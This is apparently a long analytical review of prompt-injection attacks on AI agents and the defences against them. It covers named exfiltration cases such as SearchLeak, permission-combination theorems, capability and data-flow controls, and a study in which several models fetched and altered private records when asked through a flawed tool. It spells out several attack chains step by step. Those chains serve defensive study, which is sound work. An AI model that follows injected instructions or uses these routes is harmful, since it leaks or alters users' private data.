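The success rate is weak evidence about commercial products. The model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, was small and is now old. The researchers placed the private data directly in its input and gave it no security instructions. Their comparison of defences is probably more widely useful. Changing the model's instructions helped only a little, while network controls, such as a list of permitted domains, were considerably more effective.

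### Testing the definitions on four cases

SearchLeak and ForcedLeak fit only the wider definition of a confused deputy. In SearchLeak, according to Varonis, Copilot already worked with the employee's own permissions. This is the standard fix for a confused deputy in the narrow sense, but it did not prevent the attack. In ForcedLeak, too, an outsider's text directed an agent that was working for an employee.

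Bing, which the Copilot page trusted, was arguably a second deputy in SearchLeak. Like the compiler, it had a privileged position, although it didn't open anything that the attacker couldn't have opened directly.

BodySnatcher looks more like a failed identity check than a confused deputy. The agent created an account for someone it misidentified as an administrator, and a real administrator would have been allowed to make that request. In Hardy's story, the problem didn't depend on a mistake about who the user was. ServiceNow's chatbot interface could be called a deputy in a broad sense, since it could start agents and did so for a stranger who couldn't. But that sense would cover almost any broken login, so it would explain very little.

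In IDEsaster, the editor is the closest match to Hardy's compiler. Some products required approval before the agent ran a program, but the agent could write a file that named a program, and the editor could then start that program with its own authority. Hardy's compiler likewise used its own authority to write to whichever file the user named. The editor's behavior meets the narrow definition if the agent takes the place of the user.

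The agent was also a deputy in the wider sense, because it wrote the file on an outsider's instructions. The attack therefore misled the agent and then the editor. But if the agent could already run any program without approval, the editor added no authority and only the wider definition applies. Hardy's remedy would be awkward to apply to the editor, because the editor normally can't distinguish files written by the developer from files written by the agent.

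### What agent frameworks check by default

Developers often build agents with a framework, ready-made code that connects a model to tools. If the framework runs every well-formed tool call the model produces, the model in effect controls how the application's authority is used. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines whether this happens in LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service.

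All three frameworks let developers limit which tools an agent can use. The June study calls this "capability gating", using "capability" in the looser sense. By default, none of them checks the values in each call against a fixed policy before the tool runs. For instance, a framework may check that an account number has the right format, but not that the company meant to pay that account.

Developers can add such a check themselves, and the study describes its findings as weak defaults rather than as vulnerabilities with CVE numbers. The study covers only public code, so Stripe's own servers may make further checks.

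Mellafe Zuvic wrote a tool call, like one a hijacked model might produce, to change the account that receives a merchant's money. LangChain's default code executed the call on a mock payment system, and a companion test with LlamaIndex gave the same result. ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's own control, blocked the call because the new account wasn't on the operator's approved list. It also blocks unlisted tools, payments above a ceiling, and calls that lack a safeguard against accidental repetition.

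| Test of ScopeGate | Result |
|---|---|
| 48 prepared attempts to get around it | None succeeded |
| 40 rounds against a model that saw the reasons for each refusal | 29 unauthorized attempts, none succeeded |
| 10 legitimate requests | All allowed |
| 10 unauthorized payouts attempted by a payment agent | All refused |

The control's developer ran these small tests, and ten legitimate requests are too few to show how often the control would obstruct normal work. The prepared attempts exposed a mistake in an early version, which accepted a payment whose amount was "not a number". Checking whether such a value is above the limit returns false, so the payment passed.

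A companion test measured how often 27 models attempted an unauthorized action when injected text presented the action as part of the user's task. The average was 60.3% for 12 cheaper models and 18.9% for 15 flagship models, though both groups included models with high rates. These figures count attempts in a closed test environment, not successful thefts. A developer who relies on a framework's defaults and a cheap model probably has little protection.

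In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) reached a similar conclusion about an overlapping set of frameworks. They found no built-in limits on an agent's authority in LangGraph, CrewAI or AutoGen, and partial limits in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. They ran their test only on LangGraph and read code or specifications for the rest. Dantuluri and Sundi both work for VotalAI, which sells controls on agents' authority.

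### Who chooses which capability to use?

Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) proposes Hardy's remedy for AI agents. The main objection is that capabilities help only if something other than the misled model chooses which to use. The compiler's programmers could decide in advance which capability the code would use for statistics and which for debugging output. An agent's model chooses while it works, after it has read text from outsiders. If Dana's agent holds one capability for reading salaries and another for sending email, injected text can cause it to use both, without the attacker having to forge or steal either one.

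In 2016, Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, proved a more general version of this objection. By their definition, a program is free of confused deputy attacks if one of two things is true of every item an attacker wants to change:

- The attacker can't influence what the program writes there.
- The attacker could have written the same thing directly.

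The researchers proved that capabilities prevent attacks like the one on Hardy's compiler, in which the attacker tells the deputy where to write. But capabilities don't stop an attacker from influencing what the deputy writes to a place it already has the capability to change. One of the researchers' examples is a web server that copies a visitor's text into a protected database. An agent that may send email is in much the same position if its messages depend on what outsiders have written. Capabilities would be enough if the deputy never held one for anything an attacker wanted to change, but the researchers concede that this would rule out almost all practical programs.

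#### Reply: grant less, and decide outside the model

One defense is to accept that the model may make bad choices and limit the choices it has. Ordinary software outside the model decides what each task needs and checks every action. Dantuluri and Sundi write, "If the model gates access, a hijacked model grants access." Mellafe Zuvic adds that no part of the policy for these checks may come from a model's output, even indirectly, because an injection that corrupts the tool call could corrupt the policy too.

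Narrow permissions can greatly reduce the damage. Dantuluri and Sundi simulated a system with 8,100 possible actions, in which one agent passed part of its work to another. An attacker who controlled the second agent could take all 8,100 actions when that agent inherited the first one's full credentials, but an average of 1.5 when it received only the permissions its part of the task needed.

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo et al., 2026) tested this approach on office tasks. A trusted component turns the user's request into a grant that lists the permitted data, operations and destinations. An agent can pass on part of its grant but can't widen it. Suppose one agent summarises a confidential contract and asks another to format the summary. A hidden clause tells the second agent to send the contract's terms to an outside address. The system blocks this because the second agent's grant allows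 it to send text only to the user. One small model attempted the attacker's action in 42 of 45 trials and another in 44 of 45, and the system blocked every attempt.

The protection depends on what the grant allows. When the researchers added a single outside destination to the grant "for convenience", 30 of 45 attacks succeeded, even though the software that checked each action hadn't changed.

A destination that the task needs may also be visible to outsiders. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no system of this type can then prevent a leak if it checks neither the content nor the amount of what the agent sends. In their proof, a harmless public comment and one that contains a secret have the same recorded sender, purpose, data type and destination, so a system that checks only those things must allow both or block both.

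The experiments show the same limit. In longer conversations with one of the models, the share of attacked tasks that leaked data fell from 84% to 20%. All the remaining leaks came from code review, where the agent's job was to post comments that outsiders could read. In a related test, a filter that looked for the secret itself stopped every leak but also blocked four of five legitimate tasks, because those tasks involved sending confidential material to people entitled to it.

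#### Reply: check where the values came from

Rajani and colleagues propose provenance tracking, which labels each value with the sources that influenced it. The system refuses to write a value to a protected place if an untrusted source influenced it. The full form prevents every attack that meets their definition. But almost anything a language model writes might depend on anything it has read, so a strict version could stop an agent from doing much after it opens one outside email.

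*AgentCap* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) applies a looser version to the most important details, such as the recipient of a payment. The recipient has to appear in a trusted source, such as the user's request. If it appears only in text from outsiders, the system refuses the payment. Otherwise the agent gets a capability, which lasts thirty seconds and covers one call in the paper's banking example.

The researchers tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two standard sets of tasks for measuring prompt injection:

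| Model and test | Attacks that succeeded without AgentCap | With AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 45.6% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.4, AgentDojo | 33.2% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, InjecAgent | 23.2% | 8.6% |
| GPT-5.4, InjecAgent | 12.0% | 0% |

When no attack was under way, AgentCap lowered the share of tasks the agents completed by between 3 and 12 percentage points. Each result comes from a single run. The researchers wrote the policies before the tests, but they wrote them for the tools and tasks in those tests. A company whose employees make less predictable requests would find it harder to write policies in advance.

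Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o only changed what the agent told the user, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. The others used details that the policy didn't protect, or text from sources that nobody had labelled as untrusted.

The method can also block legitimate work. If Dana asks her agent to pay the invoice in her inbox, the recipient's details may appear only in an outsider's email. AgentCap would block the payment unless the policy treated that part of the email as trusted, in which case a forged invoice could also pass.

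AgentCap also treats the user's request as trusted, so it can't protect against attacks such as SearchLeak and BodySnatcher, in which the attacker's words arrive as the user's request.

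## Why permissions that are safe apart can be unsafe together

Calling an agent a confused deputy emphasizes whose authority it used, and for whom. Another common explanation is based only on which flaws and permissions a product has at the same time. On this view, an agent is dangerous because it combines flaws and permissions that were harmless separately.

### The argument

For old bugs, the argument has three premises:

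1. The flaw was harmless because at least one precondition for exploiting it was missing.
2. The new agent supplies whatever was missing.
3. Once all the preconditions are present, an attacker can use the flaw to do harm.

If all three premises are true, the vendor can no longer rely on its earlier judgement that the flaw was harmless. But each premise is false in some cases.

The first premise holds for Bing's image search. Outsiders could already make it fetch an address, but they had no secret to put in that address. The premise doesn't hold for BodySnatcher if AppOmni is right that the weak connections arrived with ServiceNow's agents, because then the flaw was never harmless. It also doesn't hold if a triage team rated a bug low because it overlooked an easy attack. In that case the bug was exploitable all along, and an agent at most gave attackers another way to use it.

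Whether the second premise holds depends on the agent. An agent that reads only a company's own documents and can't reach the network may not add anything that was missing to exploit a particular bug. Too little is public about the Excel flaw to tell whether the premise holds in that case.

The third premise is the most doubtful when an attack depends on a model following injected instructions. A web server exposed to Shellshock ran an attacker's commands every time, but a model may follow injected instructions only occasionally or not at all. The word "can" in that premise may then mean anything from near certainty to one chance in a thousand.

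The vendor has to assess the flaw again, but may find that it is still minor, for instance because the agent can't reach anything valuable.

### Calculating what an attacker can reach

Researchers often write dependencies of this kind as rules of the form "A and B give C", meaning that if A and B are both true, C becomes true as well. The closure of a set of starting conditions is everything that results from applying the rules until nothing new appears. In symbols, for a starting set A:

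C₀ = A

Cₙ₊₁ = Cₙ together with the result of every rule whose conditions are all in Cₙ

The closure, cl(A), is the set at which this stops growing. With a finite list of possible results, it always stops.

SearchLeak, in which a link made Copilot send out part of an employee's mail, fits this form well. Varonis published enough detail to write the attack as five starting conditions and four rules:

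| No. | Condition | Follows from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The employee clicks the attacker's link | Given |
| 2 | Copilot treats search text as instructions | Given |
| 3 | Copilot can read the employee's mail | Given |
| 4 | The browser displays output before the safeguard acts | Given |
| 5 | The page allows pictures from Bing, whose server fetches outside addresses | Given |
| 6 | Copilot follows the attacker's instructions | 1 and 2 |
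| 7 | Copilot's answer contains a picture address with private text in it | 3 and 6 |
| 8 | The browser tries to load the picture | 4 and 7 |
| 9 | The private text reaches the attacker's server | 5 and 8 |

The starting set is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}. The first round adds 6, the second 7, the third 8 and the fourth 9. A fifth round adds nothing, so the closure is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9}, which includes the leak, 9.

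Removing any one starting condition takes 9 out of the closure:

| Condition removed | What the rules still add | Why the attack stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Copilot never receives the attacker's text |
| 2 | Nothing | Copilot only searches for the words |
| 3 | 6 | Copilot has no private mail to put in the address |
| 4 | 6 and 7 | The safeguard turns the picture code into harmless text |
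| 5 | 6, 7 and 8 | The page's policy blocks the request |

This agrees with Varonis's claim that its attack needed all three weaknesses (conditions 2, 4 and 5). The attack also needed the other two conditions, although neither is a flaw. Employees click links, and Copilot's search is useful because it can read their mail.

Without Copilot, the calculation includes only an employee who clicks links and a Bing server that fetches outside addresses, and none of the rules applies to either the employee or the server.

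But the result can be wrong if the list of rules is incomplete. Suppose the page had also trusted a second service that passes requests on, as the Copilot page in EchoLeak did. That would add condition 10 and a rule that conditions 8 and 10 together give 9. Removing Bing would then no longer prevent the leak, but an analyst who didn't know about the second service would conclude that it did.

Adding a condition can enlarge the closure but never shrink it, so the list has to include a safeguard's absence or failure as a condition. Condition 4, for example, is that the safeguard acts too late. An analyst of the Therac-25 would likewise have to list "no hardware interlock."

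### Spera's theorem

Cosimo Spera, who works at the company Minerva CQ, turned this idea into a theorem about AI systems. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, uses "capability" in the looser sense. Let F be a set of forbidden outcomes. A set of abilities A is safe if its closure contains none of them:

cl(A) ∩ F = ∅

Spera proved that two sets of abilities can each be safe while their union is not. The proof is a counterexample with two abilities, u₁ and u₂, and one forbidden outcome, f. The only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together produce f.

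- cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, which is safe.
- cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, which is safe.
- cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, which is unsafe.

Two safe sets of permissions can be unsafe together only if some rule joins conditions with "and". If every rule had only one condition, any unsafe result would trace back to a single starting ability. That ability would belong to one of the two sets, so that set would already have been unsafe.

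A vendor therefore can't establish that a product is safe by testing its parts separately, however carefully. But the theorem shows only that safe parts can be unsafe together, not how often this happens.

Spera also looked for rules with "and" in 900 records of AI systems using several tools, taken from two public benchmarks. In 383 of them (42.6%), at least one step needed two or more earlier results together. An automatic method identified these steps in one of the benchmarks, and Spera had not yet repeated the analysis on two other benchmarks. Most such steps are presumably harmless. In Spera's example of booking a trip, finding the best price requires the traveller's profile, a flight search and a hotel search. The figure suggests that such steps are common when AI systems use tools, but it doesn't measure how many of those systems are unsafe.

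Two of the paper's other theorems appear to be wrong. Spera claims that an extra ability never adds more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it. But in the three-element example, u₂ adds one item to an empty set and two items (u₂ and f) to a set that already contains u₁. Spera also claims that checking whether an unsafe set is minimal, meaning that removing any one element would make it safe, is computationally hard. But removing each condition in turn and recomputing the closure, as in the SearchLeak calculation, is an easy way to check. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can take very long because there may be an enormous number of them. Neither problem affects the main theorem, which anyone can verify by hand.

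#### Older results

Spera acknowledges that the failure of safe sets to combine safely is "not a new mathematical observation" and that security researchers have studied it for decades. A follow-up paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), shows that calculating the closure is the same as running a program in a simple form of Datalog, a database query language. Database researchers already know how to update such a result when a rule changes, so a vendor that adds one feature wouldn't have to redo the whole analysis.

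In 1976, Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman proved that when users can pass on permissions and create new users and files, no general method can always determine whether somebody could eventually obtain a particular permission. The closure is easy to calculate because it works with a fixed list, but this limits its use for agents, which can also create things. In BodySnatcher, ServiceNow's agent created a new administrator account, and an analyst would have had to anticipate that possibility to include it in the list.

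McCullough's 1988 result is closer to Spera's. It concerned non-interference, the property that what people do with secret data has no effect on what outsiders can see. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites McCullough as showing that two systems can each have this property and lose it when connected.

### How often do safe parts combine badly?

Wang and colleagues tried to measure this for agent skills. A skill is a package of instructions, often with scripts, that adds an ability to an agent. Users can install several from public registries, and in many products the agent can use them all in the same session.

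The researchers collected 1,520 skills from one registry, ClawHub. A program searched each skill's text and code for signs of eight abilities, such as reading files, sending data over the network or starting other programs. The researchers also listed ten combinations of abilities they considered dangerous. For example, an agent that can read files and send data over the network could leak the files.

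Of the 1,520 skills, 869 had a dangerous combination by themselves. The other 651 had none, but when the researchers checked all 211,575 possible pairs of them, 47,075 pairs (22.25%) had at least one.

Many of these were false alarms. The program looked for words and patterns, so it could treat a phrase such as "no API keys needed" as a sign that a skill used secret keys. A human reviewer therefore examined 200 of the flagged combinations. After weighting for how common each type was, the researchers estimated that 18.2% were real risks, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.3% to 27.4%. If a pair's matches are either all real or all false, about 4% of all pairs, or roughly 8,600, are risky.

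These estimates are rough. The only reviewer saw the verdicts of two AI models before deciding. The program's labels for file reading, which mattered in most of the flagged pairs, agreed with a second check by an AI model hardly more often than by chance.

#### Whether a model uses the combination

An agent that has the necessary abilities may not use them. In an isolated test, the researchers gave models pairs of skills that together made it possible to download and run a program, then asked them outright to do so. In nine trials per model, Claude Haiku 4.5 issued commands for both steps every time. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to download the program in eight trials but never tried to run it, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time.

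As a control, the researchers gave six models from other companies the same request and changed only the skills. These models had no tools, so the researchers judged whether their written replies complied.

| Skills installed | Replies that complied, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| None | 17 |
| One skill from the risky pair | 12 |
| The other skill from the risky pair | 11 |
| Two unrelated skills | 12 |
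| The risky pair | 11 |

Installing the risky pair of skills didn't make the models more likely to carry out a request. Their behaviour depended on the request and the model. Wang and colleagues conclude that the installed skills determine what an agent could do, while the model determines whether the agent does it.

The control supports the second half of that conclusion better than the first. In the Claude tests, the agent already had a command line, which can download and run programs without any skills. The models in the control couldn't run anything. Neither test shows a pair of skills giving an agent an ability it didn't already have.

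The test also resembled a user making a bad request more than an outsider hijacking an agent. In a separate set of 27 trials with injected instructions, no model attempted the forbidden action. The third premise therefore can't be assumed, and whether it holds may change when a vendor changes models. Switching an agent to a cheaper model could make an old bug exploitable even if every permission stayed the same.

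### Two rules of thumb

Most developers won't write out rules and calculate a closure. Two well-known rules of thumb each list a few broad conditions that should not all hold at once.

#### The lethal trifecta

EchoLeak combined the three conditions of the lethal trifecta: private data, an attacker's text and a way to send data out. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against giving all three to one agent. In the notation above, the trifecta is a single rule whose three conditions together let an attacker steal the data. Willison worries especially about users who combine tools from different vendors, because no vendor sees the whole combination. A single tool can also meet all three conditions, as did a GitHub tool that could read public reports written by strangers, open private code and publish changes that anyone could see.

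Willison doesn't think detecting, say, 95% of injected instructions is good enough. He recommends removing one of the three conditions altogether, and usually finds the ability to send data out easiest to remove. OpenAI did this with Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing network requests. Willison welcomed it in June 2026 in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, but inferred from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't protect robustly against a determined attacker. OpenAI's security chief said it made ChatGPT less useful and was meant for people at higher risk.

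It is hard to block every route by which an agent can leak private data. Anthropic limited Claude's web-fetching tool to addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared on a page the tool had already fetched. This stopped attackers from getting Claude to write private data into a new address. But the researcher Ayush Paul built a website with a link for each letter of the alphabet and got Claude to spell out a user's name by following one link after another. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on pages it had fetched.

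The alternative is a model that reliably refuses injected instructions. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that none of 720 injection attempts had succeeded against three of its newest models in Claude Code's auto mode. An outside company ran the tests at Anthropic's request. Willison said he would love to believe the problem was solved, but wanted more independent confirmation. The 720 attempts also came from only 72 scenarios. Even if those were a random sample of real attacks, the result would be consistent with a success rate of up to about 4% on new scenarios.

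#### The Rule of Two

The lethal trifecta concerns stolen data, so it doesn't cover an agent that deletes files or creates an administrator account. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is broader. Until models can reliably resist prompt injection, Meta recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes input that may be untrustworthy.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
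- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three shouldn't work unsupervised. Somebody has to approve its actions, or there must be another reliable check.

Meta's example is an assistant that reads a user's inbox and sends replies, which has all three properties. Its developer could remove one by letting it read only messages from trusted senders, keeping it away from real private data, or letting it write only to trusted recipients unless the user approves. An agent's permissions can also change partway through a task. It might first search the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens internal files.

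Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, objects that one of the permitted pairs isn't safe. An agent that reads untrusted input and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. For example, an outsider might trick an agent that manages a public forum into deleting other people's posts. Willison notes that an exception for this pair would complicate the rule.

Both rules also depend on the developer recognising which input is untrusted. In BodySnatcher, ServiceNow's agent received the attacker's words as a request from an administrator. A developer applying the Rule of Two could have classed that input as trustworthy and concluded that the agent had only two of the properties.

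Human approval is a weak substitute for removing a property. The ServiceNow agent asked for approval, and the attacker gave it. Legitimate users may also approve dangerous actions. In an Anthropic study that Willison describes, 1,053 paid testers each received one request to approve a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused. Auto mode would have blocked 89% of the commands.

### Does this flag almost everything useful?

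A serious objection to this kind of analysis is that it assumes the worst about every combination of permissions, and useful agents nearly always need a combination. An email assistant has to read messages from strangers, see private correspondence and send replies. Meta admits that some "highly sought-after use cases" will be hard to fit into its rule, such as background agents, for which asking for approval would be disruptive or ineffective.

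If a user installs 20 skills, chosen at random from the 651 in the skills study that were safe alone, those skills form 190 pairs. At the rates Wang and colleagues found, a checker would flag about 42 of those pairs, of which about 8 would be real risks. The user would have to work out which ones were real, and would probably start ignoring the warnings long before then.

The objection is strong against using the closure to decide what to forbid, but weaker against using it to decide what to change. In SearchLeak, Microsoft wouldn't have to stop Copilot from reading mail, because making output safe as the browser displays it would also break the attack, and users would lose almost nothing. Of the conditions an attack needs, an old bug may often be the easiest to remove, since nobody depends on it.

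Still, some products can't remove any of the conditions, because each is a feature that people want. For those products, a more precise approach is to track where the data goes. An agent that can both read salaries and send email may never put a salary in an email.

### ChainCaps

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, take this approach. Three of them also worked on the skills study. Their software sits between an agent and its tools, and gives each piece of data a budget, which is the set of places the data may still go. When a tool combines several pieces, the result may go only where all of them could go:

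B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ)

Here x₁ to xₖ are the inputs to tool t, y is its output, and Pass(t) is a limit placed on the tool itself. Because the budget is an intersection, it can shrink but can't grow as data moves from tool to tool.

Suppose an agent summarises a salary spreadsheet together with some public news. The agent may display the salaries to the user but not send them anywhere. It may both display and send the news. The summary therefore gets a budget that allows only display, and ChainCaps blocks any attempt to email it. A person can make an exception by issuing a signed permission that works once, for one specific action.

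A label such as "secret" would be less precise than a budget, because a company may allow some data to go to one website but not another, or into one folder but not an email. Ten possible destinations give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sets of permitted destinations. A system that gives each piece of data a single label would need a different label for each set, whereas a budget needs only ten yes-or-no entries, one per destination.

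As with provenance tracking, the difficulty is that anything a model writes may depend on anything it has read. ChainCaps assumes that it always does, so once the agent has read the salaries, everything it writes later in the session inherits their restrictions. On a set of harmless tasks designed to be difficult, ChainCaps raised false alarms in 45% of cases, or 20% when it started afresh for each task.

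#### Results and limits

The researchers tested five models on 56 attack tasks and 26 harmless ones, running each task three times. Between 25% and 68% of the attacks succeeded without ChainCaps, depending on the model, and between 0% and 4.8% succeeded with it. The agents using ChainCaps still completed at least 96% of the harmless tasks, and each tool call took a median of 0.13 milliseconds longer, which no user would notice.

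The attack tasks concentrated on dangerous combinations, so the rates without ChainCaps don't show how often ordinary agents fail. The results also depend heavily on the descriptions that tell ChainCaps what each tool does and where each kind of data may go. In a separate test, the researchers varied how well people had written them:

| Who wrote the descriptions | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks completed |
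|---|---|---|
| An expert | 100% | 100% |
| Someone with a checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
| Someone without guidance | 27.3% | 50% |

Poor descriptions made ChainCaps both less secure and less useful. If the test is representative, a company that installed it without investing in good descriptions would block about a quarter of the attacks and half of its employees' legitimate work.

ChainCaps also can't control actions it can't monitor. In some of the remaining attacks, the agent either wrote a script that sent the data later or passed the data through a chain of commands. The researchers suggest adding operating system or network controls for these cases.

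An old web flaw can create the same blind spot. In the salary example, ChainCaps lets the agent show the summary to the user because displaying data seems harmless. SearchLeak sent data out at that step, when the employee's browser requested a picture in Copilot's answer. A budget that allowed display would also have allowed the leak, unless whoever wrote the descriptions knew that displaying an answer could send data over the network.

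## How much of the danger comes from the agent

Listing the conditions an attack needs, as in the SearchLeak calculation, doesn't show how much difference the agent makes. Someone who blames the agent may mean that it makes a flaw easier to exploit or that it makes the result worse, and an agent can do one without the other. For example, it might help an outsider reach a bug that was already serious, or turn a bug that anyone could already trigger into a way to read private mail.

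### Easier to exploit, or worse when exploited?

One way to sort the public cases is to ask what an attacker could have done with the same weakness if the product had no agent:

| Case | Without an agent | Did the agent make it easier to exploit? | Did it make the result worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchLeak and EchoLeak | Anyone could use the Bing or Teams service, but had no secret to send through it | No | Yes |
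| ForcedLeak | The domain's new owner could supply pictures, but needed a way to place one | Yes | Yes |
| BodySnatcher | An impostor could talk to a chatbot with fixed workflows | No | Yes |
| ShadowPrompt | A website could run code on one subdomain | No | Yes |
| IDEsaster | A stranger had to get a developer to open and trust a project | Yes | Yes, for data theft |
| Excel | Not public | Unclear | Probably |

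Most of these cases support the claim that agents make the result worse. BodySnatcher is the clearest example, because an impostor needed the same secret and email address with or without the agents, and the agents affected only what the impostor could do next.

The answer depends partly on what counts as the flaw. The Hacker News wrote that prompt injection makes the old types of bug in SearchLeak "reachable again", which suggests that they are easier to exploit. That description is reasonable if the flaw is the whole route from an employee's mailbox to the attacker's server, but it isn't quite right for Bing's image search, which outsiders could always reach.

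*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes a clearer case of an agent making a bug easier to exploit. A program that lets agents manage Amazon cloud accounts had a bug that could make it run extra commands. The program often runs on a developer's own computer, where outsiders can't contact it directly, but a coding agent may read an outsider's text in a project file and pass it to the program. The program existed only to serve agents, however, so the bug was not a dormant one.

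### The TicketOracle experiment

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also built TicketOracle, a deliberately flawed concert website, and tested it with seven models. Its chat assistant answered questions about events, prices and reviews, and had one tool, which fetched any web address the model gave it. The tool didn't check those addresses, which created a server-side request forgery flaw. An administrative service on the same machine could list and delete users. It accepted requests only from that machine, so an outsider couldn't contact it directly, but the assistant's tool could.

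The attacker could send chat messages and post reviews, and tried five things:

1. **Probing:** find out whether a particular service was running on the server.
2. **Data leak:** read users' private records.
3. **Change:** alter or delete records.
4. **Blind change:** do the same through an address that returns an empty reply.
5. **Planted review:** leave instructions in a review, which the assistant would read when another visitor asked about that concert.

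The attacker typed the first four attempts directly into the chat. The attacker always supplied the address, so the model never had to work out what to attack.

The researchers ran the tests in April 2026, with ten attempts for each model in each scenario. They then repeated the tests with hardened instructions, which listed the permitted addresses and events and told the model to refuse anything else. The table shows how many of the ten attempts succeeded. It leaves out the direct attempts against hardened instructions because they all failed.

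| Model | Probing | Data leak | Change | Blind change | Planted review | Planted review, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

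With the ordinary instructions, 143 of the 280 direct attempts succeeded (51%), compared with 11 of the 70 that used a planted review (16%).

#### Why some models refused

GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 refused throughout, probably because of their training. The researchers noticed that newer models resisted simple tricks known from earlier work, but didn't test why. They also didn't refine their attacks after a refusal, so the refusals show only that the models resisted fairly simple attempts, not that they would resist a persistent attacker.

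The ten attempts also took place in sequence in a single conversation. Claude's refusals grew shorter and firmer, from long explanations to almost single words. A model that can see whether it refused or complied earlier may be more likely to do the same again, so these ten attempts provide less evidence than ten separate conversations would.

The models that refused only some requests didn't consistently refuse the most harmful ones. Gemini changed records every time but never probed for services, although probing is arguably much less serious. The scoring may also miss some failures to refuse. Except for blind changes, an attempt counted as successful only if the assistant made the request and repeated the result in its answer. A model that fetched private records but didn't display them would have scored zero.

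#### What the hardened instructions did

The hardened instructions made direct attempts easy to handle, because the models only had to refuse any requested address that wasn't on the list. The planted review was harder to handle because it reached the model as part of the website's own data. Llama treated the review as though it had authority to override the list. This was possible because the list was only text in the model's instructions, and the tool itself still accepted any address.

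The researchers say that hardening "amplified" the attack on Llama, whose failures rose from six to ten. But they had also added text to the review to get around the hardened instructions, and that text may have caused the rise. They don't report similarly adapting the direct attempts, and better direct attempts might have succeeded.

The application and the possible harm were the same in every test, but the number of direct attempts that succeeded ranged from none to all 40, depending on the model. This is good evidence that the model affects how easy a flaw is to exploit. It is weaker evidence about the effect of adding an agent to an old product, because the flaw was in the assistant's own tool and the tests didn't include a version without an assistant for comparison.

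### What severity scores can express

The published scores give no consistent picture of how much an agent adds:

| Case | CVSS score |
|---|---|
| SearchLeak | 6.5 from Microsoft, 7.5 from NVD |
| Excel | 7.5 from Microsoft, 4.7 from NVD |
| BodySnatcher | 9.3 |
| ForcedLeak | 9.4 |

Microsoft called both of its flaws critical, although none of their scores falls in the critical CVSS band. The Excel record shows how two scorers can reach different results. CVSS version 3.1 calculates separate figures for exploitability and impact before combining them:

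| | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Must the victim do something? | No | Yes |
| How much data is at risk? | High | Low |
| Does the harm spread beyond the faulty component? | No | Yes |
| Exploitability | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| Impact | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| Score | 7.5 | 4.7 |

(CVSS adds unrounded figures, increases the total by 8% if the harm spreads, and rounds up.)

The record doesn't include reasons for these choices. NVD's would suit an ordinary cross-site scripting flaw. Microsoft's make more sense for a flaw that lets Copilot collect and send out data without the victim's help, but that is a guess.

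If Microsoft had judged that the Excel bug required the victim to do something, that change alone would have lowered the bug's score from 7.5 to 6.5. SearchLeak received these same two scores, so Microsoft and NVD may have disagreed about whether to count the employee's click.

A CVSS score can reflect an agent's effects if the person scoring the flaw knows about the agent. The scorer can record that the attack needs no action from the victim, that a lot of data is at risk, or that the harm spreads to another component. A company that has switched the agent off can use the environmental metrics to lower the score for its own systems.

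However, CVSS doesn't measure how likely a model is to follow an attacker's instructions. TicketOracle would get the same score with Llama as with Claude, unless the scorer used a rough substitute such as attack complexity, which can only be low or high. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break* (2026), which applies CVSS to AI systems in healthcare, reports that such substitutes give quite different attacks similar exploitability values.

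*SkillVetBench* (2026), a method for checking agent skills, adds that CVSS doesn't measure how skills make each other more dangerous. Skills in its data exposure category scored only 1.84 on CVSS, but the method still rated them suspicious because their instructions could lead an agent to send data out. The "suspicious" rating comes from the project's own scale, so it isn't independent evidence against CVSS.

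A published score also stays the same when a vendor later attaches an agent, unless somebody rates the flaw again.

### Confirmed attacks

Microsoft and ServiceNow knew of no real attacks that used the flaws in their products. When the US agency CISA assessed the Excel flaw in March, it also recorded no exploitation. In late October, a statistical forecast in the same record gave the flaw about a 1.3% chance of being exploited within the next thirty days. Two real attacks in 2026 provide better evidence, though neither clearly involved an old bug.

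#### Cline

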